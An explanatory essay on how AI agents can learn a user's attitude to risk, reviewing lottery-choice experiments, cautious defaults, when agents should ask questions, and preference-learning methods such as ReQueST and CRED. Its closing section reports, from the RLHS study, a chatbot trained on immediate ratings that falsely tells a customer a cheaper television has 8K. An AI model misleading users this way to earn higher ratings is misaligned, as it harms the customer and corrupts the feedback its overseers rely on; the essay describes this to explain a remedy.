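| The person's written instructions | 71% | 9.2 |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% | 9.6 |
| A standard economic model fitted to those choices | 75% | 9.8 |

The agent that saw the earlier choices made about 0.4 more correct predictions per person than the agent that saw the instructions, or one more in every 33 predictions. The gap is too large to be chance across 267 people, but no single user would notice it. Neither source added much to what the model could guess about a stranger. The instructions added 0.8 correct predictions per person, and the earlier choices added 1.2.

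Some of the stranger's 8.5 must come from pairs on which nearly everybody agrees. In two of the 13 pairs, one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payoff, and the agent with the choices got 99 per cent of those right. It got about 70 per cent right on the other 11.

The economic model in the last row is expected utility with the same kind of utility curve that Holt and Laury used for their price list, plus random error. Its one-point lead over Claude could easily be chance. Claude therefore seems to have learned little from the 13 choices beyond what a simple formula can capture.

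Most of the useful information came from very few choices. An agent that saw two choices from the more difficult pairs did as well as one with the written instructions. With two choices from the easy pairs, it reached only 68 per cent, which makes sense because choosing an obviously better lottery reveals almost nothing about a person's attitude to risk.

### Choices that break the standard rule

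Six of the 13 pairs tested for patterns like the one Allais found. Suppose a man prefers a certain $15 to an 80 per cent chance of $20. He then prefers a 20 per cent chance of $20 to a 25 per cent chance of $15. (The probabilities come from the experiment, but the prizes here are only for illustration.) If winning nothing has a utility of zero, his first choice means that

$$u(15)>0.8\,u(20)$$

and dividing both sides by four gives

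$$0.25\,u(15)>0.2\,u(20)$$

so expected utility theory requires him to take the 25 per cent chance of $15. Economists call this reversal the common ratio effect, because the second pair multiplies both chances of winning by the same factor. In Allais's own version, the common consequence effect, the two options share a chance of the same prize, and people's choices change when that shared part is removed.

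Ellis and Huang counted how often, up to a maximum of four, each person's first 13 choices showed either effect, in the usual direction or the opposite one. A quarter of people showed none, about half showed one or two, and the rest three or four. For people with none, the two agents were about equally accurate. Each additional instance lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the instructions and by 2.6 for the agent with the choices. For people with all four, the agent with the choices was therefore more accurate by about seven points, or nearly one choice in 13.

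Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences are more complicated and harder to put into words. The man with the $15 would have to explain that he prefers a smaller prize if it is certain, but the larger prize if neither is certain. If he writes only "I like to play it safe", his agent will choose the wrong option in the second pair.

Some of these people may have been choosing carelessly, but that is probably not the whole explanation. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would show two reversals out of four on average, and nobody could predict their choices well. However, careless answers affect a record of choices more directly than they affect a paragraph of instructions. If carelessness explained everything, performance should have dropped at least as much for the agent given the choices as for the agent given the instructions, and it dropped less.

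### Why Claude wrote better instructions

Ellis and Huang also had Claude write instructions based on each person's 13 choices, using the same guidance that people had received. An agent following Claude's instructions was right 73 per cent of the time, clearly more often than one following people's own instructions and about as often as one given the choices themselves.

Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239, or roughly 40 words. People used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude, and Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people. An instruction like "go for the highest chance of winning" leaves out how much smaller a prize the person would accept for a slightly better chance. A rule about how much average payoff to give up for safety covers far more cases.

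The researchers conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. That is probably right, but 40 words also suggests that many people didn't try very hard, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A further piece of evidence is weaker than Ellis and Huang make it sound. They found smaller differences between a person's two agents when the person's instructions were closer in meaning to Claude's. They describe the gap as essentially closing, but by their own estimates, a perfect match in meaning would still leave an average difference of nearly eight points in one direction or the other. Similarity explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in that difference.

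The quality of the instructions also depends on which model writes them. When the researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, it was 71 per cent accurate with instructions it had written itself, no better than with people's own. It reached 74 per cent with Claude's instructions.

An agent could therefore draft the instructions from a person's past choices and ask her to correct the draft. A written sentence is easier for her to check than what the agent has inferred from a list of decisions. If the draft says that she always insures against irreversible losses, she might reply that the insurance was her ex-husband's idea. Nobody in the experiment edited a draft, so we don't know whether such corrections would make the agent more accurate.

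### Choosing between the two agents

Before making their new choices, people decided which of the two agents they would rather rely on. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent picked the one that turned out to be more accurate, which is not clearly better than guessing. Most people (82 per cent) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their expectations. Those who picked the agent based on their instructions expected it to be more accurate, but on average it was less accurate. Those who picked the agent based on their choices were right that it would be more accurate but greatly overestimated the difference.

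They had to choose before seeing any predictions from either agent, and the two agents would disagree on only a quarter of the new choices, or about three per person. Judging by the averages, the agent with the choices was right on about 1.8 of those and the agent with the instructions on about 1.4. With so few disagreements, luck often decided which agent did better. Even someone who knew which agent would serve her better over a thousand decisions could easily have picked the one that did worse over these 13. The 56 per cent is therefore weak evidence that people lack insight into themselves, and better evidence that a developer who offers users this choice should show them some sample decisions first.

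A real agent would usually have both written instructions and earlier choices, and would need to decide what to do when they conflict. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 per cent of the time. Ellis and Huang think the difference may come from how the two companies train their models, but they did not test this. Since the earlier choices were a slightly better guide, Claude probably lost some accuracy by following the instructions so often.

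But accuracy here means predicting what the person would do, and people may want something else from an agent. A man who knows he is too timid with his savings might tell his agent to be bolder than he is. Clatterbuck and colleagues call this "do as I say, not as I do". An agent that followed his instruction would serve him well, but many of its decisions would count as errors in the experiment. When instructions and past choices conflict over something important, the agent should ask which the person wants it to follow.

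### How far this conflicts with trusting behaviour and self-reports

Clatterbuck and colleagues, writing for the research institute Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, rank the evidence differently. They trust actual behaviour more than hypothetical choices, and people's general descriptions of their willingness to take risks more than their preferences between lotteries. They think it is a mistake to fit a model to hypothetical lottery choices, because the results depend too heavily on the size of the prizes, the probabilities and the context. This seems to directly contradict Ellis and Huang's finding that lottery choices worked better than what people wrote about themselves.

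Most of the conflict arises because the groups compared different things. Ellis and Huang paid people according to their choices, so the choices were actual behaviour, though only with small sums. Their participants also wrote rules for choosing between lotteries. Rating one's general willingness to take risks is a different task, in which people seem to draw on years of real decisions. Ellis and Huang did not give an agent such ratings, so we don't know whether the ratings would have worked better than the 13 choices.

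The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones. Two pairs were earlier ones with the prizes multiplied by ten, and the other easy and hard pairs were slight variations. The Allais-type pairs changed more, with new probabilities and a 95 per cent chance in place of the certain prize, but they had the same structure. It is not surprising that choices between lotteries predict choices between similar lotteries, but the experiment does not show that they would predict what someone wants from spinal surgery. For an unfamiliar risk the order might even reverse, because a statement like "I don't take chances with anything I can't undo" applies to an operation, while a preference for a certain $15 may not.

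Clatterbuck and colleagues favour instructing agents in words, partly because general self-reports fit easily into a prompt. They warn that this works only if the user knows her own attitude to risk and can express it, and Ellis and Huang show that this limitation matters even for small gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues also expected machine learning to do better than any fixed theory of risk, but on these lotteries a fixed theory did as well as Claude. However, 13 choices may be too few for a more flexible method to do better.

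They suggest placing a user in a broad category based on her general self-report, then refining it through questions that come up in use. A travel agent might ask, for example, whether she would accept a longer layover for a smaller chance of delay. Guessing the category from her age and sex would be easier but is likely to produce stereotypes. One small model tested in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) classified 94.5 per cent of fictional women as risk-averse, but only 24.5 per cent of fictional men.

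### Proxy or tool

An AI agent may not need to copy its user's attitude to risk, which has been the aim so far. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of an agent's role. A proxy agent represents its user and should take the risks the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool aims for good results at a level of risk that its developers consider sensible, and the user picks from a few ready-made versions.

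Pension providers already offer a similar tool. In one comparison that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce, a conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1 per cent a year between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14 per cent. An aggressive one would have returned 10 per cent a year, with a maximum loss of 44.4 per cent. A saver can choose between these without describing her attitude to risk.

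Which model is better depends partly on whether people care about risk in itself or only about how things turn out. Suppose a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet, which pays off and leaves her slightly richer. If she was cautious only to make sure she had enough money, she has lost nothing. If she also minds having her savings gambled with, the bet harmed her even though it won, and a proxy should never have made it.

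An agent can also serve its principal badly by copying her caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many people would refuse a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would be more willing to accept a hundred such flips. A single flip loses money half the time, while a hundred flips win $12,500 on average and lose money overall only about 7 per cent of the time. An agent that makes hundreds of small purchases a year is in a position like that of someone offered the hundred flips. If it copies her reluctance each time, it will probably leave her poorer without making her any safer.

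The operation happens only once, so the woman can't offset a numb leg with better results from future operations. The same agent might therefore act as a tool when it decides whether to buy a refundable fare, and as a proxy when it answers the hospital. Developers may also set limits on the agent in either role. An investment agent shouldn't put all of a client's savings into lottery tickets, however much he enjoys risk.

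### Cautious defaults

A proxy that doesn't know its principal's attitude to risk needs a default. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that anyone deciding for another person should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude, unless they know that person's own attitude. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the seat belts in the back are broken. He would need everyone's permission to drive them anyway, but he could stop to fix the belts and arrive late without asking, even if all the passengers would have preferred to leave on time.

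The example is persuasive, but Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts the harm of losses but not of missed gains. A client whose adviser kept her out of the stock market may be much poorer for it, although her account statements won't show what she missed. Treating missed gains as less important than losses already assumes a good deal of risk aversion, so it can't justify a cautious default.

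This objection has some force in the case of the woman with back pain. A cautious agent would decline the operation, and she might spend another eleven years in pain. But the agent has a separate reason to hesitate. She may get another chance at surgery, but if she loses the feeling in her leg, she can't get it back. Keeping her options open would matter even if she were fairly willing to take risks.

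An agent has a default attitude to risk even if nobody chose one for it. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Rethink Priorities, offered nine models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a certain number of tokens. A model that maximizes its average payoff should switch to the certain option at about ten tokens. When asked to choose for a human by estimating what that person would want, four of the nine, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, were no more cautious than when they chose for themselves. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were the most cautious, switching at about eight tokens.

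Under Holt and Laury's formula, a person with typical risk aversion would accept between 5 and 7.5 tokens if she valued tokens like dollars. All nine models therefore seem to have underestimated how cautious people are. The comparison is rough because the stakes were hypothetical and every gamble had even odds. The leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Opus 5 gave up about 5 per cent of the average payoff for certainty when that payoff was $10, and about 15 per cent when it was $10 million.

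However, Opus 5's caution varied with how the options were presented. Its switching point moved by up to 1.5 tokens, while those of the three other models in that test hardly moved. (Mikaelson and colleagues write that Opus 5 was the most stable of the four, but their figures show it was the least stable.) A developer who wants a cautious agent will have to build in that caution and test it.

### What an answer is worth

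Defaults matter less if the agent can ask. Suppose it can take a gamble for its principal or leave it, and leaving it is worth 0. The gamble is worth +10 to her if she tolerates risk and −40 if she doesn't. From what the agent knows of her, there is a 70 per cent chance that she does. Taking the gamble without asking is worth

$$0.7\times 10+0.3\times(-40)=-5$$

so the agent should leave it, even though she would probably have wanted it. It would have to be more than 80 per cent sure of her tolerance before taking the gamble made sense. Caution follows from the numbers here, because a mistake in one direction costs four times as much as a mistake in the other.

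If she always answers correctly, the agent can take the gamble exactly when she would want it, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Without asking, the best it could do was 0, so the question is worth 7. If her answer is right with probability $q$, and the agent takes the gamble only when she says yes, the question is worth

$$V(q)=0.7\,q\times 10-0.3\,(1-q)\times 40=19q-12$$

At 75 per cent accuracy this comes to 2.25, about a third of the value at perfect accuracy, because a mistaken yes leads to such a large loss. Below about 63 per cent the agent should decline regardless of her answer, so there is no point in asking.

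The agent can compare these values with the burden of interrupting her. If that burden is 3 on the same scale, the agent should ask when her answer will be reliable but not when it will be right only three times in four. In the latter case, asking a second question and acting only on two yeses would raise the value of asking from 2.25 to about 3.2, provided that her errors on the two questions are independent. If both questions contain the same misleading phrase, the second question adds little or nothing.

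The result also depends on how sure the agent is initially. If it is 90 per cent sure, taking the gamble without asking is worth 5, and a perfectly reliable answer adds only 4. Under Buchak's principle, the agent would still decline, unless being 90 per cent sure counts as knowing the person's attitude. Someone also has to supply the −40 figure. If the true figure were −15, the agent should take the gamble without asking even if it were only 70 per cent sure.

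To ask the woman on the plane, the agent must persuade the hospital to wait until she lands, and the hospital may give the slot to someone else. But if the agent would otherwise decline the slot, it loses almost nothing by trying, since declining gives up the slot anyway. Using the figures above, and assuming that her answer is reliable and that there is an even chance the slot will still be available, waiting is worth 3.5.

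She also needs time to think when the agent asks her a question. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian. It had alerted the person supervising it only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from this that an agent doesn't get real approval by asking at the last second. The message "Accept surgery? Reply within one minute" might protect the developer from blame, but it would be a poor way to find out what she wants.

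### Whether agents ask at the right moments

*ACCORD* (2026) tests how well agents discover what users want when shopping or booking travel for them. It has 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks, with a language model playing the user. Some users have preferences they will mention only if asked, and some would accept less than they first request. Others want something unavailable and must agree on an alternative. The rest form preferences during the task, such as a user who sees a running shoe with a carbon-fibre plate and realises that she wants one.

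The five models were mostly from 2025, and even the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in fewer than 30 per cent of tasks. The models usually handled preferences that a direct question would reveal. They did much worse with preferences that formed during the task, particularly in shopping, where they satisfied at most about 30 per cent of such preferences.

Reminding the models to consider asking did not help consistently. In one version of the test, they had to state before each step whether they had any doubt to raise with the user. Llama 3.1 then asked so many questions that it completed only 23 per cent of the travel tasks, down from 96 per cent. Claude's average number of messages per completed travel task rose from 4.5 to 7.5, and its overall score barely changed. Newer models may do better, and real users are less predictable than simulated ones. Still, an agent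 evidently needs information about what to ask, which a general instruction to ask when unsure doesn't provide.

People probably form many of their preferences about risky choices while considering them. If the agent asks the woman whether she has any concerns about the operation, she may truthfully say no. She might discover one only when the agent mentions that, with a numb right leg, she may have to give up driving.

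## Choosing which hypothetical risks to ask about

An agent that can interrupt its principal only once or twice shouldn't ask a question whose answer it could have guessed. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that decisions made under uncertainty can reveal more about a person's preferences than decisions with obvious answers. In one of their examples, an official must decide whether to quarantine a traveller who may be carrying a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test comes back negative, no official would quarantine the traveller, so the decision reveals nothing about the official's preferences. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, an official who cares most about individual freedom may decide differently from one who cares most about public health.

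### The odds at which a decision changes

Laidlaw and Russell study yes-or-no decisions that can go wrong in two ways. A doctor, for example, can treat a healthy patient or fail to treat a sick one. Let a needless treatment cost $c$ and a missed case cost $1-c$, with no cost for a correct decision. If the probability of disease is $q$, treating has an expected cost of $(1-q)c$ and not treating has an expected cost of $q(1-c)$. A doctor who minimises expected cost therefore treats when

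$$q(1-c)\ge(1-q)c,\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q\ge c$$

Suppose a doctor treats at a 30 per cent chance of disease but not at 20 per cent. Then $c$, the probability above which she treats, lies between 0.2 and 0.3. She therefore considers a missed case $(1-c)/c$ times as bad as a needless treatment, which is between 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 and 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad. Watching her treat patients who are almost certainly ill, or send home patients who are almost certainly well, would not narrow this range.

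The number of decisions an observer needs depends on how many of them fall near the threshold. To estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough to see

$$m=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If patients' probabilities of disease are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then $p_c=1$, and 74 decisions give $c$ to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. If every case is clear-cut, $p_c$ is zero and no method can find $c$, however many decisions the observer sees.

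These results assume that the observer knows the probability of disease in each case, but the doctor doesn't have to use all the evidence. If the observer knows that she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, much the same formula works with probabilities based on those two signs. If the observer has to work out which signs she uses, further conditions apply, and halving the margin of error roughly quadruples the number of decisions guaranteed to be enough, instead of doubling it.

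The woman on the plane has never made a decision about surgery, so her agent has no past choices to observe, but it can choose which odds to ask about. It could ask whether she would accept an operation with a 50 per cent chance of relief, then 75 per cent if she refuses, and keep halving the remaining range. Four accurate answers would locate her threshold to within about 3 percentage points. Laidlaw and Russell prefer to observe real decisions, partly because people respond differently to odds they read about and odds they have experienced. The agent has to accept that problem for a first operation because it can only ask about hypothetical ones.

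### Measuring what an answer would teach

Most preferences involve more than one threshold. Someone who wants a robot to bring her coffee may care about speed, spills and how close it comes to her face. Active preference learning gives each consideration an unknown weight and keeps a probability distribution over the possible sets of weights. The program picks a comparison, records the person's choice, updates the distribution and repeats. The update uses the probability of each answer under each set of weights, which usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model.

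Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose the comparison with the highest expected information gain, which they write as

$$I(\omega;q\mid Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q\mid\omega,Q)\big]$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $q$ is the answer and $\omega$ is the person's weights. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no answer, it ranges from 0 bits (the answer is certain) to 1 bit (both answers are equally likely). The first term is how unsure the program is about the answer. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the preferences she might have. A good question therefore has an answer that the program can't predict but the person can give confidently.

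Suppose an agent thinks its principal is equally likely to be tolerant or cautious about surgical risk, and is considering three questions.

| Question | Chance of yes if tolerant | Chance of yes if cautious | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you accept an operation with an 80 per cent chance of success? | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Would you accept a harmless pill that is certain to work? | 99% | 99% | 0 bits |
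| Would you choose the first of two equally good surgeons? | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

Before the first question, the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. If it knew whether she was tolerant, it would still have 0.47 bits, so the question is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information about her. After a yes, the agent is 90 per cent sure that she is tolerant. An equally good question would then provide only 0.21 bits, and less if she would repeat the same mistake. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, and show that the agent should stop when no question would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty.

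But the same amount of information is worth more when the decision is important. An agent could learn a lot about a woman's taste in hospital food without learning whether to accept the operation. The value of information is a better measure because it is how much the answer would improve what the agent does, as in the earlier calculation of whether to interrupt her. Calculating it is practical with two possible actions but usually impossible for a robot with millions, so researchers use information gain or other substitutes.

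### Judging behaviour that no agent has performed

A program can only pick the best question from those available to it. A robot that shows people clips of its own past behaviour can't ask about driving off a cliff until it has done so. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed ReQueST, a three-step method that instead generates hypothetical behaviour for people to evaluate.

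First, a program uses recorded behaviour to build a simulator of how the world responds to actions. Second, it uses the simulator to create hypothetical behaviour, and a person labels each moment as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels, and the program uses the networks to create further examples. Third, when the person is satisfied with the predictions, an agent plans its actions using the simulator and the learned rewards.

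The second step produces four kinds of hypothetical. The first contains moments where the neural networks' predictions differ, since a label there is likely to change those predictions. The second contains behaviour with very high predicted scores, so that the person can catch bad behaviour that was wrongly scored. The third contains behaviour with the lowest predicted scores, which adds examples of danger that normal operation would rarely produce. The fourth contains behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled.

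For each kind, the program looks for the sequence of events $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ scores how useful the example would be, $p$ is how likely the simulator considers it, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of realism. With $\lambda$ at zero, the program may produce scenes that could never happen.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on recognising handwritten digits, steering a point across a square and driving in a racing game. In the square, the agent started from one corner during learning and from the opposite corner, close to a trap, afterwards. ReQueST identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods limited to questions about real behaviour identified none of the unsafe positions, because their agents had never reached the trap during learning, and those agents later failed 75 per cent of the time. The researchers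 had designed the square to produce this contrast. When the starting corner stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse.

The users in these tests were also programs that labelled everything by a fixed rule, so unlike people, they could not be confused by a strange picture or upset by a crash. Unrealistic examples helped in the square, but realistic ones worked best in the racing game. Reddy and colleagues note that people might find the unrealistic examples in that game hard to interpret. The tests probably make unrealistic hypotheticals look more useful than they would be with real people.

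In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with contractors. The task was to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena, and in one version the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that a program could learn to simulate it. Then, over ten hours, contractors watched simulated clips and drew a curve for each one to show how well things were going at each moment.

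The resulting agent collected two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and contractors caused all the remaining ones by mistake while exploring. An agent trained on simple labels of good, neutral and unsafe barely managed one apple, so detailed feedback mattered a lot.

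This is good evidence that people can teach an agent about a danger without letting it happen. It doesn't show that they can discover what they want this way, because the researchers told the contractors to score clips by the distance to the nearest apple and to give negative scores near the edge. Rahtz and colleagues also assume that people can recognise an unsafe state when they see one. Anyone can see that falling off a platform is bad, but people can't tell from a picture of a numb leg how bad it would be to live with one.

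### Changing the surroundings too

Sometimes a setting offers no behaviours that would make a good question. For example, if every street on a delivery robot's map is asphalt, comparing routes on that map can't show whether its owner would rather it crossed grass or gravel. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) introduced CRED, a method that changes the map as well as the routes.

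CRED draws many possible sets of weights from its current probability distribution over them and keeps a few that differ strongly from one another. For each set, it plans the route that would be best if those weights were correct. It then calculates the information gain for every pair of routes and repeats the process on altered maps, using the results so far to decide which alteration to try next. CRED shows the owner the pair with the highest information gain it has found. Because each route is the best one under some set of weights, her choice is evidence for one set over another, which it often wouldn't be if the routes were random.

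In tests with ten simulated users, CRED learned the right rewards within 15 questions. The next-best method sometimes failed, and took about 25 questions when it succeeded. On grid maps not used for learning, CRED's routes earned on average 0.7 per cent less than the best possible reward, compared with 4.4 per cent less for the closest competing method.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) then tested its method on 25 people against one that used random routes on random maps. For each method, people answered six questions about a robot carrying coffee across a table and six about a delivery route. With CRED, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97 for the table and 0.78 for the route, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for the random method. The difference on the table task could have been due to chance. People rated CRED's questions 6 out of 7 for ease, and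 the random ones 4.5.

As with the apples, the researchers gave participants the preferences to convey, telling them to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. People can evidently convey a preference they already have in mind by answering six well-chosen questions, but the study can't show whether those questions would help someone who is still making up her mind.

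An agent could use the same idea in the surgery case by asking the woman whether she would accept the operation if the numbness wore off after a year, or if it affected her hand instead of her leg. If she would accept temporary numbness but refuses the permanent kind, the agent has learned that permanence worries her more than the sensation. This works only if the weight she gives each factor stays the same when the situation changes, which Tung and colleagues assume. If she constructs her preference as she answers, she may form a different one for each altered situation.

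### When people don't follow expected utility

The doctor's threshold shows how she compares the two mistakes only if she judges risks by expected utility, which Laidlaw and Russell list among the limitations of their work. The clips in ReQueST and the routes in CRED do not require this assumption, because each shows one definite course of events. However, an owner's choices between such clips may reveal how much she minds spilled coffee, but they do not show how she regards a 1 per cent chance of a spill. An agent that estimates this by multiplying her dislike of spills by 1 per cent is assuming that she judges risks by expected utility.

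Assuming expected utility can cause large errors when the odds change. Suppose a pedestrian weights a 1 per cent chance of a collision as if it were 6 per cent, but weights a 50 per cent chance at close to its true value. A learner that assumes expected utility, and is fitted only to her choices about rare collisions, will estimate that she considers a collision six times as bad as she really does. It will predict her choices about rare collisions well, but for an even chance of a minor bump it will overstate her aversion to the risk by a factor of about six.

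In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (July 2026), Tung, Wu and colleagues tested whether a learner could avoid this mistake by using cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians that could take seven actions, such as stopping or turning left. For each action in each scene, they ran 50 simulations and recorded the robot's progress, how smoothly it moved, how close it came to people, how far people had to swerve, and any collisions.

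Simulated users then compared the actions. Some followed expected utility, while others followed prospect theory, with either typical or exaggerated probability distortion and loss aversion. One learner assumed that users followed expected utility, while the other estimated the user's attitudes to probability and loss along with the weights on progress, collisions and other factors. The researchers scored each learner by its regret, which is how much worse its chosen actions were than the user's own choices in new scenes.

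The expected-utility learner did best when users followed expected utility, since it had fewer parameters to estimate. When users followed prospect theory, the other learner did much better. Its regret kept falling as it saw more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher, so more data won't necessarily make up for a wrong model of risk.

A formula generated all the preferences, so it is not very surprising that each learner won when the users matched its assumptions. The experiment shows how damaging a mismatch could be, but it doesn't measure how often people create one, and Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. Ellis and Huang's results with real lottery choices give some reason for doubt, because a simple expected-utility model predicted those choices as well as Claude did. However, their prizes were small, and people who broke the standard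 rule more often were harder to predict.

Fifty simulations are also too few to include the rarest accidents reliably. About 60 per cent of the time, a collision with a 1 per cent chance would not occur in any of the 50, and the robot would then treat the action as free of that risk.

To separate how a person values an outcome from how they weight the odds, a learner has to ask about the same outcome at several probabilities. The agent on the plane should therefore ask about numbness at 2 and 50 per cent as well as 20. As with the woman's reaction to the surgeon's 20 per cent, the learner should copy the person's weighting of the odds only if it is part of what they want and not a misjudgement.

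### Informative questions and answerable ones

Repeatedly halving the range soon leads to odds at which the woman could choose either option. Participants in the kidney study were least consistent on such hard trade-offs, so her answers may be least reliable on the questions that look most useful.

Bıyık and colleagues found this problem in an older method, which picks each question to rule out as many possible preferences as it can. To learn how fast someone wants a robot to move, the method might offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Two identical options would get its best possible score. Information gain avoids this because it subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer, which is highest when the options are identical. In a study with 15 people in simulations and 12 with a real robot, participants found questions chosen by information gain easier to answer. In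 the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. These participants, unlike CRED's, had ranked the considerations themselves.

So the most informative question isn't always a hard one, at least early on. Suppose the woman's threshold for accepting the operation is either a 60 or a 90 per cent chance of success, and her answers become more consistent the further the offer is from her threshold. If she answers a question about 75 per cent correctly 95 times out of 100, her answer gives the agent 0.71 bits of information. Later the agent may need to know whether her threshold is 74 or 76 per cent. She would then answer the same question correctly only 55 times out of 100, and her answer would give the agent 0.007 bits, about a hundredth as much.

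Experiments with people show a similar pattern. In *DAPPER* (2025), participants judged which of two robot postures was closer to a target. They called about 60 per cent of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but every preference they stated was correct once the postures differed enough. *Beyond Labels* (2026) suggests choosing the question with the most expected information relative to the demands it places on the person, such as mental effort or time. An agent that did this would tend to avoid asking about fine distinctions that take a person a long time to resolve.

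But all these methods assume that a question is hard only when the person values the options almost equally. A question about a risk someone has never faced can also be hard because she can't picture the outcome, and she may not realize that she can't. If asked whether she would accept a numb leg in exchange for a life without pain, the woman might immediately and sincerely say no because she imagined a wheelchair. The formula would score her confident answer as highly informative. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) illustrates a similar method by finding a user's preferred shade of blue, which works well because the user can see the colours.

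Telling people what to concentrate on may help with some of these questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot identify the considerations its earlier lessons covered poorly, choose comparisons that differ on them, and ask the person to concentrate on them. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations of what to concentrate on each improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. The method assumes that someone who follows the instruction ignores everything else. If the agent asks the woman to concentrate on the numbness, she may give it more weight than she would in an ordinary week. The agent should therefore use her answer to learn about the numbness and ask separately about the operation as a whole.

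The agent also doesn't need her exact threshold. The hospital is offering an 80 per cent chance of relief, so the agent can stop asking and take the slot if she would accept 60, or decline it if she would refuse 95. If her threshold seems close to 80, further questions will produce mostly noise, and under expected utility either choice would serve her about equally well. That holds only if she has pictured the numb leg correctly. If she has imagined it as far worse than it is, her real threshold could be 50, and asking about different odds would not reveal the mistake.

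## Showing simulated outcomes before asking for a judgement

An agent could try to correct the woman's picture of the numb leg by showing her how the operation might turn out before asking what she thinks of it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, use this idea to train AI advisers. They worry about raters who score advice as soon as they have read it. To judge its value, these raters have to forecast what will happen after someone follows it, and much of the information they use comes from the adviser. An adviser trained on their scores can do well by making the forecast rosier instead of improving the advice.

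In one of their examples, a customer asks a shop's chatbot for the cheapest television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. One set with 8K costs $1,438. Another costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give the resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings tells the customer that the cheaper set has 8K, and the customer buys it. Liang and colleagues call it "positive illusion" when a chatbot exaggerates or invents good features and plays down bad ones.

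### A forecast the adviser can distort

Suppose the television is worth +50 to the customer if it has 8K and −50 if it doesn't, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it does. Buying it is worth 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × (−50) = −20 on average. If the chatbot convinces her that the chance is 90 per cent, she will expect +40, which is 60 points too high, and will probably rate the conversation highly.

Liang and colleagues call her forecast the foresight value and write it as

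$$\overrightarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b^H(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether the set has 8K, and $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $EU$ is the value she can expect from what she goes on to do, and $b^H$ is her belief about the world. The chatbot can influence that belief. The expected hindsight value replaces it with the belief of a simulator, $P^W$:

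$$\overleftarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

In the second formula, her state of mind still affects what she buys, but it no longer affects whether the set has 8K. If the simulator gives the set a 30 per cent chance of 8K, talking her into buying it earns the chatbot an average of −20, however excited she was at the till.

A language model plays the customer. It talks to the chatbot, chooses one of three products or buys nothing, and learns whether its purchase has the required feature. It does the same with another shop's chatbot, then says which shop served it better. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons to train each chatbot. In most of the experiments the customer had "partial hindsight", meaning it learned only about the product it had bought. With "oracle hindsight", it learned about all three.

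### What the theory covers

*RLHS* claims that the simulator can be the AI's own model of the world. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to manipulate the customer. This requires keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, because a simulator that had read "this set has 8K" might repeat it.

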